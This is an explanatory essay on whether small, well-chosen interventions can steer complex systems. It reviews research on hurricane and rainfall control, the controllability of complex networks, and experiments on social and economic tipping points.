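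By a rough calculation, if the winds of unseeded hurricanes typically rise or fall by 20 per cent during a test, a team would need about 60 seeded hurricanes and as many unseeded ones to reliably detect a true reduction of 10 per cent. Even after relaxing their safety rules, STORMFURY's planners expected only about two suitable Atlantic storms a year, so the trial would have taken about thirty years. A cleverer team with the same aircraft would have had to wait as long unless it could produce a larger effect, so unpredictability narrows the advantage of skill here by making it slow to learn what works.

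### From seeding to steering

In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed treating weather control as a feedback problem, in which small, carefully designed disturbances steer the atmosphere towards a chosen outcome (as summarised in Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026, *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*). His controller would use each storm's forecast to work out a different disturbance for it, whereas STORMFURY's crews had applied one theory to every hurricane.

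Simulations of such control can easily overstate what a controller could achieve. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies treated a single simulation without intervention as the truth and compared it with a controlled one, over periods longer than anyone can forecast. This comparison assumes that the controller knows what the storm would otherwise have done. A real controller has only imperfect measurements and a forecast that gets worse with time.

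Japan revived the subject in 2022 with Moonshot Goal 8, a government research programme that aims to make the country safe from extreme wind and rain by 2050. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's targets for 2030 are to show in computer simulations that realistic interventions can reduce the damage from typhoons and extreme rain, and to carry out experiments to verify those interventions. Much of the research since 2022 has used a test that hides the true state of the weather from the controller.

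### A test in a toy model

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, introduced the test with a model that has only three variables. Edward Lorenz had published it in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28-z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

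Here $x$ measures the strength of the circulation, while $y$ and $z$ measure temperature differences. On a graph, the state traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. It circles one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The controller's task is to keep the state on one wing, which represents keeping the weather out of a dangerous pattern.

The *control simulation experiment* works like this:

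1. Run one copy of the model as "nature". The controller never sees its true state.
2. Every eight time steps, give the controller a reading of the three variables, with random errors of about 1.4 units in each.
3. Combine the reading with the controller's previous forecast to produce three slightly different estimates of nature's present state.
4. Run all three estimates forward. If none of them crosses to the other wing, wait for the next reading.
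5. If at least one crosses, pick one forecast that crosses and one that stays. If all three cross, look for one that stays among the forecasts from earlier readings.
6. Take the difference between the bad forecast and the good one, scale it to a fixed size $D$, and use it to nudge nature at each of the seven steps before the next reading. Then repeat.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps for each combination of settings and counted a trial as a success only if the nature run never left its wing. One circuit of a wing takes about 75 steps, so a successful controller has to keep the run on the same wing for more than a hundred circuits.

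Very small nudges were enough. With forecasts four circuits long, a controller that could push only $y$ or only $z$ succeeded with nudges a little above 0.04, which is about 3 per cent of the typical measurement error and an eighth of the error in the controller's own estimate of where nature was. Nudges in random directions did not work.

The controller also needed a long enough forecast, and it rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits. A crossing takes about 2.3 circuits to develop on average, and Miyoshi and Sun suggest that this may be the shortest useful forecast. If two controllers could push equally hard, one that forecast four circuits ahead would usually succeed, while one that forecast only two would nearly always fail.

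Larger nudges often made control worse. Once $D$ rose above about 0.2, a nudge could be comparable to nature's own movement in a single step, and some nudges did harm. Many were responses to false alarms, in which a forecast crossed but nature would not have. Others failed to prevent a crossing immediately. When the nudges were small, the false alarms did no damage, and the nudges that seemed to fail were essential in combination. Control got worse when Miyoshi and Sun removed them. When the nudges were large, removing both kinds improved control considerably, but only a controller that already knew the future could have identified which ones to remove.

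### When better measurements did not help

Miyoshi and Sun also ran trials in which the controller measured only some of the three variables. Measuring $x$ alone gave the poorest estimates, with a typical error of 0.91, almost three times the 0.32 from measuring all three. The poorer estimates did not lower the success rate.

| Nudge size $D$ | Successes out of 40, measuring $x$ only | Successes out of 40, measuring all three |
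|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 21 |

Differences of one or two trials are not meaningful, but the gap in the bottom row is too large to be chance. At 0.02 nearly every trial failed, whichever variables the controller measured, so better observations of nature did not make up for a slightly weaker push.

This is probably partly because the task needs little information. Errors in this model grow by only 7 or 8 per cent, on average, between readings. By the data-rate theorem, about a tenth of a bit per reading should be enough to keep up with that growth, and both controllers get far more. The poorer estimates also produce forecasts that differ more from one another, so one of the three forecasts may cross sooner and prompt an earlier response. This might help with small nudges, where false alarms are harmless,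 but it cannot easily explain the result with large ones.

This complicates the claim that better knowledge always helps, but the trials varied only how accurately the controller knew the present state. Every controller had nature's exact equations, and all the trials in the table used forecasts of four circuits. In this model a controller gained from seeing further ahead and from pushing in the right direction, but not from knowing the present state more accurately.

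The timing of interventions also matters. In *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, Liu, Huang and Lall call their proposal "Weather Jiu-Jitsu" because it uses the atmosphere's own motion to redirect it. Their controller acts only when the local Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors are growing at that moment, passes a threshold, and then searches for the sequence of nudges that uses the least energy. In the same Lorenz model, with random noise added, it kept the state on one wing for 2,000 steps by intervening at 201 of them. Nearly all the nudges used less than 0.03 per cent of the system's energy, measured by the squares of the variables.

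When the model started close to the boundary between the wings, the controller made about as many interventions, 214, but the early ones took more than 0.5 per cent of the system's energy. With high thresholds, the controller acted less often but also had to push harder. A strategist who recognises trouble early can therefore succeed with a push that would be too weak later. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) has since extended the approach to a model whose behaviour changes with the seasons. Its controller learns from past behaviour which patterns tend to lead to dangerous ones, and its warnings coincide with periods of rapid error growth.

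### One simulated cyclone

The real atmosphere has far more than three variables. In October 2025, Sawada and colleagues ran the test on a detailed weather model, and they knew of no earlier published study that had done so. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone over a square of ocean 2,000 kilometres wide, using a grid with cells 5 kilometres across and 50 vertical layers. They made 101 versions of the storm with slightly different humidity, chose one at random to stand for the real storm, and gave the other 100 to the controller as its ensemble.

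Their method, *Ensemble Kalman Control*, reuses the mathematics that forecasters use to correct a model with new measurements. A forecaster asks which present state best fits both the previous forecast and the latest reading. Sawada and colleagues put the desired future in place of the reading and ask what small change to the present would bring it about. In the simplest case, the change at place $i$ is

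$$\delta_i = \frac{c_i}{v + R}\,(r - \bar p),$$

where $r$ is the desired air pressure at the storm's centre an hour from now and $\bar p$ is the average forecast of it. The number $v$ measures how much the 100 forecasts of that pressure vary, and $R$ sets how strictly the controller insists on the target. The key term is $c_i$, which measures how closely humidity at place $i$ now goes together with central pressure an hour later across the ensemble. If the members with drier air at some spot tend to produce weaker storms, the controller dries that spot. It needs no theory of hurricanes beyond what the weather model already contains.

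A cyclone weakens as the pressure at its centre rises, so Sawada and colleagues set the controller a target of 960 hectopascals, up from about 955 at the start. The controller could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the eye. Each hour for three days, it made a one-hour forecast and chose where to act. The researchers then limited it to fewer and fewer places, keeping those where the proposed change was largest relative to the uncertainty there.

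The storm weakened at every setting except the most selective one, and the maximum wind speed fell substantially. The controller mostly dried air about 250 kilometres from the centre, near the side where the thunderstorms were strongest, and moved its interventions around the storm as those thunderstorms shifted. Less moisture reached the eyewall, so condensation there released less heat to drive the winds. STORMFURY's crews had started from a theory of the eyewall, whereas this controller compared forecasts to find a way to weaken it.

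Sawada and colleagues estimate that each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier proposal to weaken storms by cooling the sea would have had to cover about 100,000, and the researchers who assessed it judged it infeasible. But the hourly interventions move, so 72 of them would cover close to 72,000 square kilometres in total if each covered close to 1,000 and none overlapped. The main reduction is therefore in the area an operator has to treat at once.

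Each intervention would still be enormous. The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from every kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues equate this to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 per cent. They point out that thin films spread on water have cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well such films would work in the open ocean or what other effects they might have there. An operator would also have to move the treatment around the storm every hour.

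The controller also had much better information than a real one could get. Every hour it received wind, temperature and humidity readings from every second grid point, horizontally and vertically, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. The same model produced both the simulated storm and the forecasts, so the controller's physics was exactly right. Sawada and colleagues tested only one storm and did not estimate how often the method would succeed. They describe the study as a way to look for interventions and do not claim that cyclones are controllable.

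Others in the programme were less hopeful about typhoons. A few months earlier, Miyoshi, Nakazawa and colleagues (2025) published *The fourth-year overview of Japan's Moonshot Goal 8 R&D program*. They reported promising simulated reductions in peak rainfall, but found typhoons hard to influence because they are large and well organised.

### Moving the rain

One Goal 8 project tries to make moist air drop its rain at sea before it reaches land. JST's *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (2026), a set of progress reports, describes simulations of real downpours in southern Japan. In one, a controller used imaginary offshore structures to disturb the wind during a storm of August 2021 and cut the total rain in the target area by about 20 per cent. Another study used an index of likely effectiveness to choose where to place the structures,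 and cut the intensity of heavy rain by 5 to 8 per cent. It estimates that suitable occasions arise about four times a year in Kyushu and neighbouring Yamaguchi. A third study reduced regional rainfall by 4 per cent. JST also reports a separate Goal 8 simulation of the July 2020 rains, in which scattering dry ice cut the heaviest 24-hour total by 15 per cent.

Finding a good intervention in such a model takes skill, because each trial requires a simulation that uses a lot of computing. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) compared four search methods for choosing where to nudge the wind, and how hard, to reduce the rain. Each method had the same allowance of 15 to 300 simulations. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the most useful next trial, reduced the rain more than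 random search, a method modelled on flocks and another modelled on natural selection. It did especially well when there were many quantities to choose at once. All four methods had the same power over the wind, so the extra reduction came from better search, as the widening view would predict.

But a powerful search can also exploit errors in the model. Ueyama and colleagues designed interventions with GenCast, a forecasting model that learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They compared two methods on all 219 events of 2022 that passed their threshold for extreme rain. The first searched directly for the change to wind and temperature that would most reduce the forecast rain. It reduced the rain more, but in some cases the rain almost vanished without any more falling nearby, which is physically implausible. The second, their own method, kept each change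 close to the kinds of weather that GenCast had learned to predict. It removed less rain, and some of what it removed fell on neighbouring areas instead.

Learned models are fast enough to be useful in an emergency, and Ueyama and colleagues' method takes about eight seconds per event. But nobody can check its results against real weather, because nobody has carried out the interventions. A strategist who searches harder than a rival may only find more of the model's mistakes, unless the search can also reject them.

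Researchers disagree about what an operator could change. Sawada and colleagues' controller dries the air above the sea. Ueyama and colleagues rule that out because the sea replaces the moisture faster than anyone could remove it.

### In the real atmosphere

Nobody has yet used these methods to steer real weather. In the newest field test that JST describes, researchers seeded clouds from an aircraft over Toyama Bay, on Japan's west coast, in the winter of 2025–26. The experiment was preliminary, and the lessons JST lists concern how to coordinate the aircraft, how to seed and which clouds to choose. The team plans another campaign there in the winter of 2026–27 and further experiments around 2030. JST (2025) also lists a symposium talk on a field campaign to see whether dry-ice pellets can help ice clouds form. These experiments test the seeding itself, and none of them links forecasts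 and interventions in a feedback loop.

Other tools have already proved impractical in calculations. JST describes a plan to trigger rain at sea by heating the air with microwaves. A one-megawatt emitter would warm the air directly above it by about 1 degree an hour, which compares well with the heat released inside a thundercloud. But the beam would be only 40 metres wide a kilometre away, while a thundercloud can be several kilometres across, and the heating would start a cloud only in very moist air. The researchers ended the work in the 2025 financial year.

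The chaos that makes small pushes effective could also make them unreliable. In simulations of a 2015 downpour, JST found signs that slight differences in an intervention change the result in a fractal-like pattern. If the real atmosphere behaves the same way, an operator would have to deliver each push very accurately, or watch the result and correct it quickly.

As with STORMFURY, it would be hard to tell the effects of an intervention from natural change. JST names this as one of two bottlenecks in controlling typhoons, along with poor forecasts of their intensity. It also means that an operator can be blamed for things it did not do. In 1965 STORMFURY cancelled a planned seeding of Hurricane Betsy but did not tell the public. Betsy then took an unusual path and struck Florida and Louisiana, and many people believed that seeding had sent it there. Steering rain would raise the same suspicion,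 and the suspicion would be more justified if water kept from one town fell on another. Legal researchers in Goal 8 have concluded that Japan's compensation system could not adequately help people harmed by weather control, and that the country would need a new one.

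## Whether a few nodes can control a complex network

Weather researchers can test an intervention on a computer because they know most of the equations that govern the atmosphere. People who want to influence a cell, a food web or a company usually know less. They may have a map of which parts affect which others, but not know how strong each effect is or what rule it follows. A 2011 theory seemed to show that such a map was enough to find the few places from which an outsider could steer the whole system. If so, a strategist with a good map could have a great advantage over one without, even in a system too complicated for either to predict.

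### Counting the drivers

Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, describe a network as a set of nodes joined by one-way links. They assume that the nodes influence one another linearly, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu.$$

The vector $x$ lists the states of the $N$ nodes, such as the activity of each gene, and $A$ gives the strength of every link. The vector $u$ lists the outside signals, and $B$ shows which nodes receive them. The network is *controllable* if outside signals can move it from any state to any other in finite time. A *driver node* is one that needs its own independent signal.

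Since people rarely know how strong the links are, Liu and colleagues rely on *structural controllability*, an idea from the 1970s. A network has this property if it is controllable for at least one set of link strengths. It is then controllable for almost every set, so the map alone is enough to tell whether the network can be controlled.

To count the drivers, they look for a *matching*, which is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The restriction reflects the fact that a node can pass independent control on to only one other node. If $M^*$ is the largest matching in the network, any node at the end of one of its links needs no signal of its own, and every other node does. The smallest possible number of drivers is therefore

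$$N_D = \max(1,\; N - |M^*|).$$

The minimum of 1 covers networks such as a ring, where a matching link points to every node but the controller still has to drive one node directly.

In a chain of five nodes, 1→2→3→4→5, no two links start at the same node or end at the same node, so all four links belong to the matching and one driver, node 1, is enough. To see why, suppose each node changes at a rate equal to the state of the node before it. The controller picks a smooth path for node 5. The slope of that path gives the path of node 4, the slope of node 4's path gives node 3's, and so on back to the signal that drives node 1. The controller can therefore bring all five nodes to chosen states by picking a path for node 5 with the right value and slopes at its start and end.

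In a network where a hub points to four leaves, all four links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them. The network therefore needs 5 − 1 = 4 drivers, the hub and three of the leaves. If the links are equally strong, a signal to the hub moves all the leaves by the same amount, so it can't change the differences between them.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

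| Network | Nodes | Share that must be drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Votes among Wikipedia editors | 7,115 | 66.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Gene networks needed signals to roughly 80 per cent of their nodes. Several social networks needed signals to very few, and the manufacturing company needed only one, but the Wikipedia figure shows that social networks are not always easy to control. The nodes that received signals, called drivers, tended not to be hubs. Choosing people to start a social change is a different problem, because it doesn't require setting everyone's state separately.

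The number of drivers depended mainly on how many links entered and left each node. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept those counts, the number of drivers hardly changed. The counts are therefore enough to estimate how many drivers a network needs, but finding them requires the full map.

### Full control is a lot to ask for

Müller and Schuppert (2011) soon objected to the 80 per cent figure for genes. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, they pointed out that biologists had already turned mammalian cells of one type into another by boosting one to five of their roughly 30,000 genes.

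Liu and colleagues replied that changing a cell's type is not full control. A cell type is a stable pattern that the cell settles into, and moving a cell between such patterns is much easier than setting every gene to an arbitrary level. One signal to a hub is enough if the differences between its leaves don't matter. They also conceded that maps of gene regulation were very incomplete. An incomplete map can make a network look much harder to control than it is. By their formula, finding ten times as many links would reduce the share of drivers from 80 per cent to about 11.

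Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, raised a more basic problem with the 2011 model. In that model, a node that receives no influence stays as it is unless the map includes a link from the node to itself. Real nodes usually change even without outside influence. Gene products break down, and a neuron's activity returns to its resting level. Mathematically, this tendency is a link from the node to itself. If every node has one, those links form a matching of size $N$, and the formula gives a single driver for any network.

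In the hub example, suppose that each leaf drifts back to zero at its own rate once the hub stops pushing it. A leaf that fades quickly reflects the hub's recent activity, while a slower one still reflects earlier activity, so the controller can leave the leaves in different states by varying the hub over time. If all four rates differ, one signal to the hub controls all five nodes. If the leaves form two pairs, with a different rate for each pair, the network needs two drivers. If all four rates are equal, it needs four again.

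The count can therefore fall from four to one because of a modelling choice unrelated to the map. Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal can control a food web or a brain "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as a reason to doubt the method. They think it matters more whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable.

A single signal may also have to enter the network at many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, which are all the nodes that a signal reaches directly. When every node has a link to itself, the matching method gives one driver whose signal goes to all $N$ nodes. Cowan and colleagues show that the signal can go to fewer nodes, as long as all the others lie downstream of them. For the hub and leaves, the signal only has to go to the hub, but in a network where hundreds of nodes have no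 incoming links from other nodes, it has to go to every one of them.

### The price of using few drivers

*Control energy* measures the effort a controller needs. It is the squared signal added up over time, and need not be physical energy. In a network of one hub and two leaves, for example, the signal could be the hub's level, and the controller's task could be to leave one leaf at 1 and the other at −1, with no time limit.

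| Rates at which the two leaves fade | Energy needed through the hub | Energy needed with a signal to each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 102 | 6 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 3,700 | 4.2 |
| 1 and 1.01 | 325,000 | 4.0 |

In all three rows the hub alone gives full control in theory. In the last one, no ordinary controller could afford to use it.

The energy needed to control a chain through its first node also rises steeply with the chain's length. Suppose the controller of the earlier chain wants to move the last node by one unit in one unit of time, with all the other nodes back at zero by the end. Working through the first node alone takes an energy of 12 for a chain of two nodes, 720 for three and about 25 million for five. Pushing the last node directly takes at most 1. Allowing twice as long divides the energy for the five-node chain by 512.

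Extra time helps less in networks that return to rest when left alone, because the energy needed to control them soon stops falling as the time allowed grows, as Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) explain in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*. With a single control node, the energy needed for the most difficult change grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, had found the same exponential growth for any fixed number of control nodes in stable networks with symmetric links. They also found that some networks need no more energy as they grow if the number of control nodes grows in proportion.

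Yan and colleagues estimate that the greatest energy needed to change a network of $N$ nodes with $N_D$ drivers grows roughly as $e^{N/N_D}$. For 100 nodes, ignoring constants, that is about $10^{43}$ with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. But there are also about $N_D$ independent directions in which moving the network takes fairly little energy. A strategist who can choose among several acceptable outcomes would gain a lot from knowing which of them lie in those directions, but to work that out they would need to know the strengths of the links as well as the map.

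Even with unlimited energy, the controller has to calculate the signals. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested such calculations on random networks that one input could control in theory. An attempt succeeded if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of its target. When only a few nodes received signals, the computer's rounding errors made every attempt fail. Once about a fifth of the nodes received signals, the success rate jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

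Higher numerical precision changed this threshold very little. Sun and Motter compare the problem to forecasting a chaotic system, where each gain in precision also extends the forecast only slightly. It also made little difference whether they chose the drivers at random or picked the nodes with the most or the fewest links. This gives some support to the view that unpredictability narrows a smarter strategist's advantage, because knowing which nodes were best connected did not make up for having too few drivers. A more sophisticated way of choosing drivers might have done better.

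### When the network is not linear

Sun and Motter also found that controlled networks take long detours. When 15 of 100 nodes were controlled directly, the path to a target only 0.01 units away was around 100,000 units long. A motorist who wants to be a metre further back, still moving forward at the same speed, has to brake, reverse and accelerate again. Similarly, a controller who cannot push a node directly may have to rearrange much of the network before the node's neighbours push it the right way.

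The detours matter because almost every real network is nonlinear. Engineers often treat a nonlinear system as linear for small movements around a balance point, and the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke for controlling chaos depends on this. But a path that wanders far from its starting point leaves the region where the approximation holds. *Networkcontrology* (2015) therefore argues that one can learn nothing about controlling a real network from controlling an imaginary linear one, even if both have the same map.

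Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested this on models of 43 real networks of plants and their pollinators. In these models, all species collapse together when the benefits they give each other become too weak, and they don't recover by themselves when conditions improve. Jiang and Lai held one pollinator at a fixed abundance, gradually improved conditions and recorded the point at which everything recovered. They counted a species as more important the earlier this happened. They then treated the same network as linear and calculated how often each species appeared in the smallest possible sets of drivers. One network had about a trillion such sets.

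In most of the networks, nodes that ranked high in one ranking tended to rank low in the other. Well-connected pollinators were the best ones to protect, but the linear theory gave higher ranks to species with few links. In part of yeast's gene network, four of the genes that the linear theory picked most often could not revive the system at all.

This is strong evidence against using lists of driver nodes to plan a rescue. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, because the two rankings rate nodes for different tasks. Reviving everything at once is like raising all the leaves of a hub together, and the obvious way to do that, even in a linear network, is to push the hub. Full control requires setting the leaves separately, so it uses the leaves as drivers.

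Other methods start from the system's nonlinear behaviour, including one that Sean Cornelius, William Kath and Adilson Motter proposed in 2013. Liu and Barabási explain that such methods use the *basin of attraction* of the desired state, which is the set of starting points from which the system would reach that state without help. The controller only has to push the system into the basin. But finding a suitable push generally takes a model good enough to simulate the system.

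*Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) describes a method that needs less. The controller overrides enough nodes to break every feedback loop, along with any nodes that have no incoming links, and holds them at the values they would have in the desired state. Without feedback loops, the remaining nodes can't sustain a different state, so for a broad class of systems they settle into the desired one. In a ring of five nodes, overriding one is enough. The controller doesn't need to know the equations but does need to know the desired state, which must be one the system could maintain naturally.

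### The worm

The best evidence for the linear theory comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose roughly 300 neurons biologists have mapped. In 2017 a team including Yan and Barabási used the map to predict which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles, including one called PDB, whose function was unknown. When the team destroyed PDB, the worms made their large body bends abnormally. The team also correctly predicted which neurons in one group of motor neurons would affect movement if lost individually.

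Jiang and Lai are not convinced, because neurons are highly nonlinear and because their own linear calculation ranked muscle cells as almost twice as important as motor neurons, although signals run from the neurons to the muscles. But that calculation was about controlling every cell, while the experiment was about controlling the muscles, so it does not explain away the successful predictions.

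Their other, better argument is that one could find the important neurons without control theory, by following the paths that signals take from the senses to the muscles. If so, the experiment shows the value of the map more than that of the linear theory. Either way, predicting which neurons' loss will impair a worm's movement is much easier than making the worm go where one wants.

### What a map is worth

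Suppose a network has one hub and 1,000 identical leaves, and two rivals can each send one signal to one node, but only one rival has a map. If they have the coarse goal of raising all the leaves together, the rival with the map signals the hub, while the other has to guess and has a 1 in 1,001 chance of finding it. If they have the more detailed goal of setting each leaf to its own level, the network needs 1,000 drivers, so both rivals fail and the map gives no advantage.

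That assumes the owner can reach the hub and push it hard enough. A rival with no map of the network but access to half its nodes might do better than one who understands it perfectly but can directly control only a single remote node. In the five-node chain, for example, direct access to the last node reduces the energy needed by a factor of 25 million when time is short.

Liu and Barabási point out that different systems have different gaps in what people know about them. For communication networks, people may have an accurate map but not the rules that govern traffic. For many chemical reactions in cells, they know the map and the rules but not the reaction speeds. For interactions between human proteins, Liu and Barabási cite an estimate that the available maps cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs. A more capable strategist could probably infer some of the missing links and speeds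 from enough observations.

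## Small interventions that tip a society or an economy

A society is also a network, but people often wait for others to act before they do. Someone may ignore the first ten neighbours who change their behaviour and then follow the eleventh. An intervention may therefore achieve nothing, while a slightly larger one may change the behaviour of almost everyone. A strategist who knew how large the intervention had to be could have a large effect with few resources.

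### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a hundred people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the next, until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins in.

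A strategist could prevent the first riot by calming one person very slightly. They could start a riot in the second crowd by persuading any one bystander to join the window-breaker. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, and everyone else would follow.

The two crowds are hard to tell apart because their average thresholds differ by only a hundredth of a person. Yet Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

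More ordinary crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter also gave the hundred people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A strategist who knew that thresholds across a whole city had exactly this average and standard deviation still wouldn't know which side of the jump a particular crowd of a hundred was on, because the crowd's standard deviation would typically differ from the city's by about 0.9.

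Friendships add to the uncertainty. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers in his simulations, the crowd that would otherwise have produced a hundred rioters most often produced one, while the crowd that would otherwise have produced one rarely produced more than five or ten. A strategist would need to know everyone's friends as well as their thresholds.

### Leverage points and the price of solar panels

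The systems analyst Donella Meadows popularized the idea of small, well-placed interventions in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. She ranked twelve places to intervene in a system, with numbers such as taxes and subsidies at the bottom and the system's rules, goals and underlying beliefs near the top. She also warned that people who find a leverage point often push it in the wrong direction.

*Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) applies similar thinking to climate policy and distinguishes two types of intervention. A *kick*, such as subsidies for solar power, moves a system onto a new path without changing its rules. A *shift* changes the rules themselves. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 did this when it bound later governments to a fixed target and made them answer to an independent committee.

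The subsidies work through a feedback loop. Manufacturers learn to make solar panels more cheaply as they make more of them, lower prices attract more buyers, and the extra sales lead to further savings. The loop may never start without help, because an investor who looks only at today's cost will always choose fossil fuels, so nobody buys the panels that would make later ones cheap. A government can pay the difference in cost until solar power is competitive, after which the loop runs without subsidies.

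Farmer and colleagues report that the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1990, while deployment has grown by 26 per cent a year. If deployment caused the whole fall, each doubling of the number of panels ever made cut the cost by about 27 per cent. If another technology starts at twice the cost of its established rival and its cost falls by the same percentage per doubling, its total production has to grow about 4.6-fold before the two cost the same. A government with just enough money to pay the difference until then could make one such technology competitive. If it split the money equally between two, both would still cost about 1.5 times as much as the rival when the money ran out.

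This is why Farmer and colleagues advise against spreading investment too widely. It also gives an advantage to a government that can tell which technologies will respond. Nuclear power, they note, costs about as much as it did sixty years ago or more, so the same subsidy there might have achieved much less. But the fact that panel prices fell as sales grew doesn't prove that the sales lowered the prices. Advances elsewhere may also have made panels cheaper, and the lower prices may then have increased sales. In that case the subsidies achieved less than the calculation suggests.

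### How large a minority has to be

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who pushes and how hard. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs to name a pictured face, earning money if they typed the same name and losing money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a few confederates who pressed for a different one.

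When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of a group, only 6 per cent of the ordinary members, on average, were using the new name by the last round. When the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the ordinary members adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups of the same size, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

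The 25 per cent figure is uncertain. The experiment tested no minorities between 21 per cent, the largest that failed, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded. Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between settings. In their model it depends on how many past encounters people consider when they choose a name. Their subjects also had no reason to care about the old name, which had existed only since the start of the session.

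Small minorities get little warning that they are close to the tipping point. Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a group at 24 per cent sees very little effect and may give up in discouragement. A campaigner therefore can't easily use current results to tell a hopeless campaign from one that needs a few more members.

The confederates needed no special skill, because they only had to keep using the same name. If a cleverer minority of 20 per cent faced a less clever one of 30 per cent, this experiment gives no reason to expect the cleverer one to prevail.

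### When a bad norm survives

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) asked when people abandon a norm that has become bad for them. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, their payoffs changed until everyone would have earned more from green. Two students who chose different colours each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

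In their model, change spreads by itself once the share of people choosing green passes

$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{b}{p}\right),$$

where $b$ is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and $p$ is the largest possible penalty. If green brought no benefit, people would wait for half the group to switch. A larger benefit or a smaller penalty lowers the threshold. The model also allows for a few people who switch early because they hope to speed up the change. It predicted that they would be enough to tip a group if the threshold was below about 35 per cent, and would almost never be enough if it was much higher.

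| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Baseline, with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Baseline, with news of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
| Baseline, with smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Baseline, with a reward for leading | 43% | 3 |
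| Baseline, with instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows, but the researchers had set the payoffs and told everyone how preferences would change. Outside a laboratory, a strategist would have to estimate both.

The lower half of the table compares ways of tipping a group without changing the basic payoffs or penalties. The poll let people see that most others also wanted green. It worked in five groups out of six, whereas paying people to lead worked in three. With so few groups, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the poll and the baseline almost certainly isn't. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that rewards encouraged the boldest students but not the slightly less bold, whom a group also needs in order to tip.

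With instant feedback, students attempted change less often than in the baseline. They could see at once that most others were still choosing blue, which seems to have discouraged them. So a strategist trying to bring about change could have more success giving people accurate information about what others want than about what others do.

### Whether it pays to choose the right people

Neither experiment shows whether a campaign should choose its first supporters carefully. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that anyone in a group could meet anyone else, so no one had a more useful position than anyone else.

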